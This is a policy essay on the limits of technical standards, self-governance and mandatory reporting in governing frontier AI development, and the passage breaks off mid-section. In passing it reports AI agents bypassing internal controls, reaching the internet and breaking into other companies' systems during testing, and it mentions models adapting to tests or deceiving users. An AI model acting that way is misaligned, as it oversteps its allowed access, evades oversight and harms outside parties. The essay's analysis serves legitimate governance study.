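# Technical Standards, Researcher Conduct and Mandatory Reporting: Their Limits in Governing Frontier AI Development

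## Frontier AI and three ways of governing its development

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the systems that companies build on them. A single model can write software, answer questions about chemistry and hold a conversation. The companies that train these models, known as frontier developers, decide for themselves much of what happens between the start of training and public release. Proposals for governing this work often involve three instruments: technical standards that every developer would follow, the ethics and self-restraint of the people and firms involved, and a legal duty to report capabilities and incidents to government.

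What counts as frontier AI changes over time. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) defines frontier models as highly capable foundation models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to put public safety at severe risk. (A foundation model is trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks.) The word "could" matters because the definition has to cover models before anyone has established whether they are dangerous. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) also defines the frontier by capability and sets no fixed figure. Legislators want something a company can check in advance, so their statutes use training compute as a proxy. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train the model.

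### From training to release

A language model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, that together turn a stretch of text into a prediction of what comes next. The weights start out random. The developer feeds in text split into tokens (words or parts of words), and at each position the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. If the token that actually came next had probability *p*, the error at that point, called the loss, is −log *p*, which is zero when *p* is 1 and grows as *p* shrinks. An automatic procedure then adjusts the weights slightly to lower the loss, and repeats this over an enormous body of text and code. The developer usually then trains the model further. In fine-tuning, the developer uses a smaller set of chosen examples; in reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and the procedure adjusts the weights to make attempts like the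 high-scoring ones more likely.

The developer chooses the data, the objective and the amount of compute for training, but does not specify the skills the model will learn. It finds out afterwards what the model can do. According to Anderljung and colleagues, the loss has tended to fall smoothly as compute, data and model size grow, while particular abilities, such as modular arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Farsi, can improve quite suddenly. Researchers dispute how real these jumps are. Either way, a smooth fall in average loss is a poor guide to whether the next model will be able to help a novice make a chemical weapon.

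Developers therefore test their models through safety evaluations, which measure a model's capabilities, weaknesses and likely effects, and red teaming, in which people look for vulnerabilities and ways to misuse it. Both can show that a model is able to do something, but they are much worse at showing that it is not, because nobody can try every task and the result depends on how skilfully the testers prompt the model. Users of early language models found that telling a model to reason step by step made it markedly better at solving problems, with no change to its weights. Years after OpenAI first released GPT-3, a user came across a string of characters that made it malfunction.

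Once the weights exist, the company can use the model internally, for example to write code or run experiments, well before the public hears of it. California's frontier AI statute, SB 53 (AGORA, *California Senate Bill 53*, 2025), distinguishes this internal use from deployment, which it defines as making a model available to a third party. Giving a model to an outsider mainly for development or evaluation does not count as deployment. A developer could therefore use a model internally for months without deploying it. The statute imposes separate duties for that period, including a requirement that the largest developers provide a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risk from internal use.

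A developer can release a model in several ways. It may offer a chatbot, or an interface through which other companies' software sends requests to the model. In both cases the weights stay on computers the developer controls, and it can withdraw the service. It may instead publish the weights for anyone to download, which makes the model "open-weight" and is very hard to undo. Weights shared with a limited group can also leak. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them, and within a week users had posted copies on several websites.

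### Why harm can come before release

A rule that applies only at release does not address the risks a model can pose while it is still inside the company. The older concern is theft. Training a frontier model costs much more than running one, so a thief who copies the weights gets most of the value without paying for the training, and can do so before the developer has finished testing.

The newer reason is AI agents, which are systems that plan and carry out multi-step tasks, using tools and acting on their surroundings with relatively little human intervention. Given a goal, an agent might search a codebase, write a program, run it, read the error message and try again. Testers have to give an agent something to act on. To find out whether it can break into a network, for example, they have to supply a network, and if the test isn't fully isolated from the outside world, the evaluation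 itself can cause an incident.

In July 2026 OpenAI said that rogue agents had bypassed its internal controls, reached the open internet and compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, an AI start-up. Anthropic has disclosed that some Claude models broke into three companies' computer systems during cybersecurity testing. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) describes both cases, neither of which began with a product launch.

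Laws in California and the European Union partly address the development of frontier AI. California's definition of catastrophic risk covers a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model. The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* explains that, in the European Union, a company must tell the authorities when it knows that it is developing one of the most advanced models.

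### What each instrument relies on

A technical standard is a document, agreed through a recognised process, that sets rules, methods or characteristics for repeated use. It depends on someone being able to write a suitable rule in advance. Suppose engineers at a frontier developer find, halfway through training, that a model can break into well-defended networks. A standard helps them if its drafters foresaw something of the kind and included a rule for it, such as a requirement to test the model only on machines with no route to the internet. Otherwise, the engineers must decide what to do without guidance from the standard.

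At that point, governance depends on the conduct of the people who do the work. An engineer may refuse to continue, or may report the finding to a superior who would rather not hear it. The company may hold the model back because it promised to, perhaps in a safety framework, a published policy in which a developer states which capabilities it treats as dangerous and what it will do when a model reaches them. Such self-governance has an advantage over written standards because the people doing the work know things that no committee could have known, but they also work for the company whose plans they would disrupt.

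Reporting relies on someone outside the developer who learns of the danger and can act on it. Capability reports describe to government what a model can do, whether or not anything has gone wrong. Incident reports describe cases where an AI system has caused harm or crossed a limit. Laws differ on what counts as an incident. In the example, the developer would tell an official about the break-in ability. What happens next depends on whether the report arrives in time, and whether the official understands it and has the power to intervene.

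In practice, laws combine the three approaches. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they incorporate national and international standards. It also protects certain employees who disclose dangers and requires developers to report critical safety incidents.

Anderljung and colleagues had argued for such a combination two years before. The group of 24 included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft along with academics and policy researchers, though a first-page note states that not every author endorsed every claim. They started from three difficulties: dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, nobody can reliably stop people from misusing a model once it is in wide use, and models spread quickly through publication, imitation or theft. If all three hold, supervising only the hospitals or power companies that use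 AI misses much of the danger, and regulation has to cover the model from development onwards. They proposed processes for setting safety standards, ways of giving regulators visibility into development (disclosure, monitoring, protection for whistleblowers), and mechanisms to make developers comply, which might extend to licences for deploying or even developing a frontier model.

The paper called industry self-regulation an important first step and thought voluntary certification might help, but judged that these efforts were unlikely to be enough without government intervention. It made this forecast before any of the American statutes described below existed, and it also warned about overregulation. The structure of its proposal remains sound. It treats enforcement as a separate component because written standards and well-informed regulators do not by themselves compel anyone to act.

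### When an instrument governs

An instrument governs a developer if it makes the developer act differently from how it would prefer to act. Compliance is therefore weak evidence of governance when the developer already wanted to do what the instrument requires. For example, the California legislature noted in the opening findings of SB 53 that the major developers had already voluntarily adopted published frameworks, so a company's publishing one in 2026 is weak evidence that the statute made it do so. It would be much better evidence if a company reported an awkward test result that it had wanted to leave out.

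Four conditions have to hold for that to happen, and a reluctant developer needs only one of them to fail.

Someone must be able to write the rule precisely enough that two competent people would usually agree on whether a given act complies. "Do not train a dangerous model" is too vague. Even the basic terms are hard to define. Anderljung and colleagues conceded that their definition of a frontier model was too imprecise for regulatory use.

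Someone other than the developer must be able to check whether the developer follows the rule. This is harder for AI development than for factory emissions, because the evidence of training and internal use is mostly on computers the company owns or rents. SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets and security-sensitive passages from the documents they publish, but they must keep the full text for five years and describe what they removed as far as those same concerns permit. Keeping the full text helps only if someone eventually reads it. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) goes further by giving a yearly outside auditor access to the unredacted versions.

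The consequences of breaking a rule must outweigh what the developer gains by breaking it. They can be a fine or the loss of key staff, customers or permission to sell. Where the rule is only a professional norm or a company's promise, such losses may be the only consequences. Statutes can also fail to meet this condition. SB 53 requires every frontier developer to report critical safety incidents, but its civil penalty for failing to report them applies only to large developers.

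Finally, the people responsible for the rule must be able to revise it quickly enough to keep up with the technology. GPT-3 appeared in May 2020, and by that December DeepMind had developed Gopher, which outperformed it on a wide range of benchmarks. Legislation is slower. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the statute's main definitions, but any update still requires the legislature to act. Illinois's governor signed SB 315 in July 2026, but its audit requirement does not begin until 2028.

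One could object that this asks too much of reporting in particular. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, presents SB 53 as a way out of the dilemma between regulating early, which risks entrenching bad rules, and waiting, which leaves society exposed. The statute is meant to produce evidence for better policy later, so a report that changes nothing this year may still be useful. This is a fair defence of reporting as a source of knowledge, but the later policy will face the same four conditions, and the quality of the evidence is limited by the developer's willingness to report what it would rather keep quiet.

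### The laws as of December 2026

Three American states and the European Union have enacted rules for developers of frontier AI models. Two of the state laws take effect on 1 January 2027.

| Law | Who is covered | Start date | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; the fullest duties, and the fines, only for those with annual revenue above $500 million | 1 January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
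| New York RAISE Act | Same thresholds as California, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | 1 January 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same thresholds as California | 1 January 2027; safety frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | All providers of general-purpose models; extra duties for models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes above 10²⁵ operations | 2 August 2025; enforcement powers from 2 August 2026 | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

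The California start date comes from Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), and the New York terms come from the New York State Assembly's (2026) published text. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that an amendment cut the act's fines to a tenth of the $10 million and $30 million given in older accounts. The presumption of systemic risk appears in the European Commission's (2025) guidelines for providers, and the European fines appear in its *Article 101*.

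The American and European maximum fines differ by more than the table suggests, because the European maximum grows with the company. In California, one maximum fine equals 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company just above the $500 million threshold, and 0.005% for a company with revenue of $20 billion. The European maximum passes €15 million once turnover exceeds €500 million, and reaches €600 million at a turnover of €20 billion. The comparison is rough because fines for repeated violations can add up under the state laws. The European Commission can also ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, which might cost the developer more than the fine.

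The United States has no general federal statute on frontier AI developers. Other federal rules cover some incidents. For example, public companies must disclose cybersecurity incidents that matter to investors. Merken and Scarcella reported in September 2026 that a company may have no clear duty to tell the public about alarming behaviour it discovers in testing if there is no data breach and no harm to investors or consumers.

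## What technical standards are, how they bind and how compliance is checked

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), two of the main bodies that write international standards, define a standard as a set of rules, guidelines or characteristics for repeated use that has the consensus of the people with a stake in it and the approval of a recognised body. Its purpose is to bring about as much order as the circumstances allow. This definition, which Roberts and Ziosi adopt in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, is narrower than the everyday one, in which a standard can be almost any expectation of good work.

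Several other documents look similar to technical standards. A law binds people who never agreed to it, and a state enforces it. A benchmark is a set of tasks with a scoring rule that gives each model a number, and whoever reads the number has to decide whether it is good enough. A company policy is written by one company, which can change it at will. A code of practice may read just like a standard, but its drafters don't have to follow a standards body's procedure.

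Brundage, in *Standards, Incentives, and Evidence*, uses "standard" more loosely to mean any detailed and agreed account of what counts as "safe and secure enough". He points out that something can be a standard in the loose sense but not the strict one, or the reverse. Developers may share an understanding that is too imprecise to formalise, and committees publish formal standards that few people read.

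### Types of standard

Terminology standards define words, as ISO/IEC 22989 does for AI terms such as "bias" and "fairness". Interoperability standards let separately made things work together, as a common track gauge does for railways. Roberts and Ziosi see comparatively little demand for them in advanced AI, because one company's closed model rarely has to connect to another's. One exception is ITU-T Y.3176, an International Telecommunication Union standard that helps operators build AI into their networks.

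A test-method standard prescribes how to measure something. *A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) gives the example of ISO/IEC TS 4213, which covers how to measure how well a machine-learning system classifies items. Two laboratories that follow the same method should get comparable numbers, but someone still has to decide which numbers are acceptable.

Process standards prescribe what an organisation must do. The best known in AI is ISO/IEC 42001, a management-system standard. A company that follows it adopts an AI policy, assigns responsibilities, assesses risks, audits itself and corrects the faults it finds. The standard sets no limit on what a model may be able to do. Roberts and Ziosi cite Anthropic as one of the companies using it.

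A performance standard prescribes a measurable result but not how to achieve it. AI has few such standards. IEEE 7001, from an international association of engineers, comes close because it defines testable levels of transparency for autonomous systems, but it leaves others to decide which level a given system must reach. Older industries have much more exact standards. The American federal standard for child car seats runs to more than 18,000 words and even specifies the temperature at which testers must wash the dummy's clothes (71 to 82 °C), as the Ada Lovelace Institute's *What will the role of standards be in AI governance?* (2023) notes. Engineers can be that exact because they understand the relevant injuries and how to measure them.

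### How standards bodies write them

Only national standards bodies vote on ISO standards, so a frontier developer has no vote. National bodies that sign up to take an active part in a committee are its participating members. ISO/IEC's committee rules (2026) set out the stages of developing a standard.

| Stage | What happens | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Participating members vote on whether to start; two-thirds of those voting must agree, and at least four or five must supply experts | 12 weeks, or 8 if the chair shortens it |
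| Preparatory | A working group of experts writes a draft | Until the experts agree |
| Committee | National bodies comment on successive drafts until the chair judges that there is consensus | 8 to 16 weeks for each draft |
| Enquiry | All national bodies vote and comment | 12 weeks |
| Approval | All national bodies vote on a final text, with no further technical changes | 6 weeks |
| Publication | ISO or IEC issues the standard | |

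The minimum voting and comment periods on the usual path total 34 weeks, not including drafting time. Committees may skip some stages. Standard Norge's *Opplæringstrinn II*, a training course from Norway's standards body, shows tracks of between nine and 36 months. ISO and IEC cancel a project that has not reached the approval stage within 36 months, unless the committee has obtained its single extension of up to a year. Even the nine-month track is longer than the seven months between GPT-3 and the stronger Gopher.

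A draft passes the enquiry or the final vote if at least two-thirds of the participating members' votes are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are negative. For example, if 20 participating members vote in favour, ten vote against and no other country votes, the draft meets the first requirement but fails the second, because a third of the votes are negative.

Before the voting stages, the committee works by consensus, which means general agreement without sustained opposition on substantial issues from any important part of the interests concerned. Consensus doesn't require unanimity. The committee's leadership decides whether an objector counts as an important part of those interests. An objector that does has a right to be heard but has no veto.

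Drafting is open to more people than voting. According to ISO, working group members act as independent experts, not national delegates. However, the Ada Lovelace Institute observes that most people with the right expertise already work in industry. Outsiders also face membership fees, drafts that are not usually public and finished standards that cost hundreds of pounds. Professional societies and user groups can join as liaison organisations, which can comment but not vote. Roberts and Ziosi found very little public data on who had proposed or drafted a given standard.

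The European Committee for Standardisation (CEN) and its electrotechnical counterpart CENELEC follow a similar course. CEN-CENELEC's *European Standards* says that any interested party can propose a standard, and that once a committee accepts the project, the member countries must stop their own work on the subject. CEN allows five weeks for editing and two months for translation and national preparation. The draft then goes to enquiry, a public round of comment and national voting. *Standards in 60 seconds* (2016), a guide by the consumer organisation ANEC, explains that a draft with enough votes may go straight to publication, while any other draft needs revision and a formal vote. All 34 member countries then have to adopt the standard and withdraw any national standard that conflicts with it. Each national member may send three delegates to a CEN technical committee and vote, while other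 European organisations only observe, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Training for newly appointed TB Officers* (2026).

### How a voluntary text comes to bind

Nobody has to follow a standard merely because it exists. It acquires force when legislators, buyers or judges attach consequences to it.

The most direct way to make a standard binding is to write it into law. The United States has done this with the child-seat standard, so a manufacturer that doesn't follow it breaks the law. SB 53's reference to standards is much weaker, since the largest developers must explain how they use them but need not follow any particular one.

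The European Union usually takes a middle course. Its legislators state a requirement in general terms, and the Commission asks CEN and CENELEC for a standard that spells it out. CENELEC's *Formal Vote* describes how a contractor assesses the draft, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* adds that the Commission reviews the published text itself. If satisfied, the Commission cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal. Anyone who follows the standard then has a presumption of conformity, but only for the requirements the standard covers, as the Commission noted in its request for AI standards. A company may show that it complies with the law in some other way, but it must then persuade the authorities, whereas a company that follows the standard is presumed to comply unless someone proves otherwise. Companies often follow the standard for this reason, even though it is voluntary.

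Buyers can also press suppliers to get certified. A government can refuse to buy from uncertified suppliers, and Brundage suggests that corporate customers, investors and insurers could make similar demands. Roberts and Ziosi doubt that this will work as well for AI as elsewhere. In some industries a few very large buyers can force their suppliers to get certified, but the customers of a general-purpose model are spread across the economy and few have that much leverage.

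The last route is through the courts. Someone who sues for negligence must show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care, and a published standard is convenient evidence of what that means. Following the standard helps the defendant but doesn't guarantee success. In *The T.J. Hooper*, a well-known American case of 1932, tugboats without working radios had missed storm warnings and lost their barges. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand still held these owners liable because a whole industry may lag in adopting a sensible precaution. A court could reason the same way about an AI standard that had fallen behind what developers knew, but only after the harm had occurred.

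### The European standards for the AI Act

Europe has tried hardest to give AI standards legal weight, but its timetable has slipped badly. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, the Commission asked in May 2023 for standards for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or law enforcement, to be delivered by April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and then a second one in August 2025.

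That October their technical boards adopted emergency measures with a new target of the last quarter of 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes a small drafting group that would finish six of the most delayed texts. Drafts that did well at enquiry would skip the formal vote, and comments from the enquiry would be left for the standard's next version. Deferring comments is the most harmful of these changes, because the enquiry is the main chance for people outside the committee to correct a mistake. The European trade union confederation ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reported that the boards had also stopped registering proposals for AI standards outside the Commission's request. Anyone who wanted a European standard on a newer problem therefore had to wait.

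The first result was EN 18286, a quality management standard. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced it in July 2026. It is a process standard, covering areas such as governance, documentation and control over a system's life cycle. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates its legal effect to 14 October 2026, when the Commission's citation came into force. That was a year and a half after the original deadline for the whole set.

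Other standards remain in draft. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) went to enquiry in May 2026. iTeh Standards' catalogue entries *prEN 18282* and *prEN 18229-1* give planned dates for two more.

| Draft standard | Enquiry due | Enquiry began | Planned publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity (prEN 18282) | 27 August 2025 | 7 May 2026 | 12 January 2027 |
| Logging (prEN 18229-1) | 12 February 2025 | 28 May 2026 | 30 May 2027 |

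Both publication dates fall after the emergency target.

The European Parliament and Council amended the AI Act in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which gives the delay in standards as one reason, along with the slow creation of national authorities. All the Act's rules were originally due to apply by August 2027. Those for high-risk systems now begin in December 2027, or in August 2028 where the AI is part of a regulated product such as a machine. When a legal duty depends in practice on a standard, a late standard can postpone the duty for every company, including those that would never have complied willingly.

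The standards process has drawn complaints about openness as well as speed. In January 2025, a complainant to the European Ombudsman had pressed the Commission on the transparency rules for CEN and CENELEC and on the mix of experts in the committee writing the AI standards. On 27 November 2026, the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the standards work more open, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

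None of these standards was designed specifically for frontier models. The Act would give developers the same presumption of conformity for following standards for general-purpose models, but by October 2026 the Commission had not requested any. The Commission points developers to the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice instead.

The AI Act provided for this code as a way for developers to show compliance until a standard exists. Independent experts led the drafting, the Commission's AI Office organised it, and close to a thousand participants commented. Drafting began in September 2024 and the final text came out in July 2025, far sooner than CEN and CENELEC produced their first AI Act standard. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the last applies to models with systemic risk. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in the summer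 of 2025, xAI accepted only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused.

A company that refuses to sign the code is still bound by the Act and has to show by some other adequate means that it meets the same legal duties. Signing does not bring a presumption of conformity, which only a harmonised standard can confer. The code therefore gives signatories a convenient and officially endorsed way to show compliance, but with less legal certainty than a harmonised standard would provide. For a company like Meta, the pressure to comply comes from the Act and its fines.

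### One demand written three ways

If a legislator wants developers to test a model for dangerous biological knowledge before release, the type of standard determines what an inspector could later verify.

As a process standard, the demand might read: "Before release, the developer shall assess whether the model could help someone cause biological harm, record the method and the result, and have a named senior officer decide in writing whether to proceed." An inspector could check that the record exists, that it predates the release and that the officer had real authority. The inspector could also ask the staff who ran the tests whether the record matches what they did. A developer would comply even if it released the model after recording an alarming result, as long as the officer had made that decision in writing.

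A performance standard would set a limit, such as "With the model's help, people with no training in biology shall not succeed at a specified harmless laboratory task more than five percentage points more often than similar people using only the internet." This would give the inspector a number to check and a ground for stopping the release, but the study needed to measure it would be large and expensive. Suppose one person in ten succeeds in each group, so the study finds no difference. With *n* people in each group, the standard error of the difference is √(2 × 0.1 × 0.9 / *n*). For 20 people a group that is about 9.5 points, and the one-sided 95% upper limit on the model's effect is 1.645 times that, or nearly 16 points. The developer therefore can't show that it meets the standard, even though it found no effect. With 200 people a group the upper limit falls to 4.9 points, which barely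 meets the standard. Somebody also has to defend the choice of five points and the assumption that success at the harmless task predicts success at a harmful one.

The test-method version would read: "Testers shall put the specified questions to the model with its safeguards switched off, allow ten attempts at each, give it the specified tools, and report the share of correct answers with a margin of error." An inspector with access to the model could repeat the test and compare the scores. The instructions about attempts and tools matter because a developer that tests half-heartedly will get a low score that looks reassuring. But the standard would only require the developer to report the score, even if the model answered 90% of the questions correctly.

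A workable rule would combine all three. The process would specify who tests and when, the method would specify how, and the limit would specify which results block release. Only the limit requires an unwilling developer to hold a model back, and experts find it the hardest part to write. None of the three versions covers internal use.

### What a certificate or an audit proves

ISO writes standards but does not certify anyone. Separate certification bodies do that, and the organisation they audit normally pays them. A certificate for ISO/IEC 42001 is evidence that a company had the required procedures and was following them in the cases the auditor checked.

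Other audits test whether a claim is accurate. If a developer reports that its model failed a set of hacking tasks, an auditor might read the logs, check how much effort the testers made and rerun some of the tasks. Such audits require far more access. Brundage describes outside assessments as ranging from shallow tests through the public product to full audits that examine training data and internal documents. An auditor with access only to the public product can confirm little about what happened inside the company.

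To certify that a system is safe, an auditor would need an agreed limit on risk, a valid way to measure it and good reason to think that test results predict behaviour in use. Agarwal and Nene place certification last of five layers, after laws, standards, assessment procedures and assessment tools. They found that parts of AI governance lack standardised assessment procedures. An auditor can still issue a certificate without such procedures, but it will cover only paperwork, not the system's safety.

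The Boeing 737 MAX suggests that better standards are not enough, because aviation already had demanding ones. American rules require that a catastrophic failure be extremely improbable and that no single fault be able to cause one. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) could refuse certification, but it delegated much of the checking to Boeing employees, who acted on the agency's behalf while Boeing paid their salaries.

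The aircraft had new software, MCAS, that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. This was acceptable because Boeing's safety analysis had rated an unwanted activation as less than catastrophic, which assumed that pilots would recognise it and respond within seconds. False readings set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, and 346 people died. America's National Transportation Safety Board later found that Boeing's simulator tests had not reproduced the sensor failure or the confusing alerts that came with it.

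Part of the failure was due to concealment. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had been deceptive about MCAS with the FAA group responsible for pilot training requirements. A House committee had also documented cases where Boeing employees with delegated authority knew of safety concerns and did not report them to the FAA.

In fairness, aviation became extremely safe under delegation, and no agency could hire enough engineers to do all the work itself. Congress evidently agreed, since its 2020 reform kept the system and gave the FAA more control over who may act for it. An AI regulator should worry about where the check broke down. The rule was strict, but how strictly it applied depended on the manufacturer's judgement of severity, which the regulator was badly placed to question. A frontier developer makes the same kind of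 judgement when it decides for itself whether its model has reached a dangerous level of capability, and it has nothing like aviation's experience to draw on.

### "Trust but verify" and outside audits

SB 53 follows a "trust but verify" design, which a 2025 expert report to California's governor proposed. Singer and colleagues explain that the state trusts companies to design their own risk management, because they have much of the expertise, and requires them to disclose the evidence behind it. Government bodies have the power to check the companies' claims.

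California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish safety frameworks since January 2026, but it does not require an outside audit. Singer and colleagues say the state still needs a stronger "evaluation and assessment ecosystem". Illinois will require yearly outside audits of the largest developers starting in 2028. An auditor who can read the unredacted documents may well catch a company that breaks its own rules or misreports a test, but the audit will not make lax rules stricter.

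Auditors also come from a small field, as the career moves of contributors to the Carnegie report suggest. Since finishing their work on it, one has moved to Anthropic, another to OpenAI and a third to the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives developers' incident reports under SB 53. An auditor may therefore be examining a former colleague or a future employer, though these moves are not evidence of bad faith.

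### Licensed private oversight bodies

Ball (2025), the adviser who went to OpenAI, had earlier proposed a different arrangement in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. Ball argues that a central regulator would adapt too slowly, and that government should instead authorise and supervise several private bodies. A developer could choose to submit to one of these bodies, which would check that the developer met a heightened standard of care. In return, the law would protect the developer from tort claims (private lawsuits for damages) over its customers' misuse of its models. The bodies would compete on cost, technical standards and methods of checking, and Ball hopes this competition would lead to better methods than any single agency could find.

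Letting developers choose their overseer creates a conflict of interest, because the overseer has a reason to please them and the most lenient body may attract the most business. Credit-rating agencies had the same conflict before the 2008 financial crisis. The banks that issued mortgage securities paid for the ratings, and the agencies gave top ratings to many securities that later failed. Ball anticipates a "race to the bottom" and includes safeguards against it, with government oversight of the private bodies as the backstop. That oversight would need some of the expertise that is scarce in government, and this scarcity is one reason for using private bodies.

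A field experiment suggests that this conflict of interest is real but can be reduced. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state regulator to change this for a randomly chosen group of plants. The regulator assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had a second team repeat some of the measurements. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013) reports that these auditors were 80% less likely to falsely record a reading as within the legal limit, and that the plants cut their pollution. The second team could check the auditors' readings because pollution has agreed units and a legal limit, which tests of dangerous AI capabilities mostly still lack.

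Random assignment and central payment would fit Illinois's compulsory audits more easily than Ball's scheme, which appeals to developers partly because they can choose their overseer. His scheme is also voluntary, so a developer that expects few lawsuits, or would rather risk them than accept an overseer, can stay out.

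## The argument that uniform standards cannot govern frontier systems

The delays in Europe might show only that CEN and CENELEC managed the work badly. A more ambitious argument holds that no uniform standard, meaning one text that applies alike to every frontier developer, could govern frontier AI even if its authors worked efficiently. It has five premises:

1. A useful standard needs settled knowledge of what works.
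2. Frontier systems change faster than standards bodies can revise their standards.
3. Nobody has a validated measure of the properties that matter most, which are dangerous capability and controllability (whether people can direct, correct and stop a system).
4. Developers, models and uses differ so much that any one rule is too strict for some and too loose for others.
5. Companies, and sometimes models, adapt to the test.

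The premises describe separate obstacles, so the conclusion follows only if the obstacles together rule out every kind of standard. That is hard to show, because a standard that requires a company to keep records has very different weaknesses from one that limits a model's capabilities.

### Settled knowledge of what works

ISO has already lost one contest by standardising too early. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, it promoted Open Systems Interconnection, a set of rules for connecting computer networks that it had planned in advance with the backing of many governments. Its rival, the Internet Engineering Task Force, wanted to see a working implementation before it approved a rule, and its rules became the basis of the internet. Mueller and Yoo (2025), in *Taking Standards Seriously*, argue that ISO lost because its design was too complicated and its designers had misjudged what people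 needed from a network. They warn that a premature AI standard could fail to attract users or, if companies adopted it, give "only the illusion of safety or security".

Network engineers can tell when a protocol is bad because computers using it don't connect properly, but a company following a bad safety standard may not notice the problem until there is an accident.

The objection is that much of what a frontier developer does isn't new. Engineers have known for decades how to cut a computer off from the internet, log who uses it and restrict who can copy a file. A rule requiring developers to test agents only on isolated machines would have been useful in 2026, when agents at OpenAI and Anthropic got into other companies' systems, and writing it would not have required knowing how capable the agents were. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024)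 reports that NIST, the American standards agency, considered some topics ready for standards, including terminology, incident response plans and shared practices for testing models. NIST thought that techniques for interpreting a model's inner workings still needed basic research.

Two years later, the inclusion of testing looks optimistic, for reasons discussed below. The rest of the objection succeeds, because methods for securing the buildings, networks and files around the models are understood well enough to standardise, even though knowledge of the models themselves is unsettled.

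### The pace of change

A full-length ISO project takes three years, while frontier models change within months. In February 2026 OpenAI published an analysis that used GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. By June, a ranking of coding agents was comparing GPT-5.5 with Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. In July OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that frontier models' pass rate on the 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro, a coding benchmark, rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

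Suppose a committee had started a three-year project in August 2024 to write a standard based on SWE-bench Verified, the coding test that OpenAI published that month. The standard would come out in August 2027, but OpenAI abandoned the test in February 2026 and its recommended replacement in July of that year. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) points out that ISO reviews its standards every five years, so the committee would probably leave the text unchanged for some time after publication.

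Aviation and cybersecurity are counterexamples, because both fields have standards and both have kept changing. When a manufacturer proposes a design that the existing rules didn't anticipate, the FAA writes "special conditions" for that aircraft. It did so in 2007 for the lithium-ion batteries of the Boeing 787. Those conditions were not good enough. In January 2013, batteries on two of the aircraft failed, and one caught fire. The FAA then grounded the American 787 fleet until Boeing had redesigned the battery installation. In cybersecurity, the payment-card industry's standard requires merchants to install critical software patches within a month of release. It doesn't list the flaws, so it stays current as people discover new ones.

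Both examples depend on conditions that frontier AI lacks. An aircraft with a novel battery cannot carry passengers until the FAA has written conditions for it, whereas a frontier developer can use a new model internally without waiting for anyone's approval. The patching rule works because software companies find flaws and issue tested repairs, which merchants only have to install. There is no comparable supply of tested repairs for a model that has learned to deceive its users.

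Process standards are a better answer. Ziosi and colleagues compared five companies' safety frameworks with international risk management standards. The standards require a company to justify its thresholds, tie them to the severity and likelihood of harm, check that its safeguards work, and give the staff responsible enough resources. The companies' frameworks often left these points vague or unstated. None of these requirements depends on which model is current, so a committee could leave them unchanged for a decade. They last because they let the developer choose the tests and limits, which also makes them tolerable to a reluctant developer.

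### Fifty interviews about fairness

The fullest evidence on whether standards bodies can cope with advanced AI comes from Roberts and Ziosi, who interviewed 50 experts on AI standards. Roberts and Ziosi included people from rival institutions and from the governments and companies that use standards, because people who write standards have an interest in writing more of them. The interviews focused on harmful bias in large language models. For example, a model that screens job applications might prefer candidates with stereotypically male names. They chose this topic because researchers and policymakers have worked on fairness for longer than on most AI problems.

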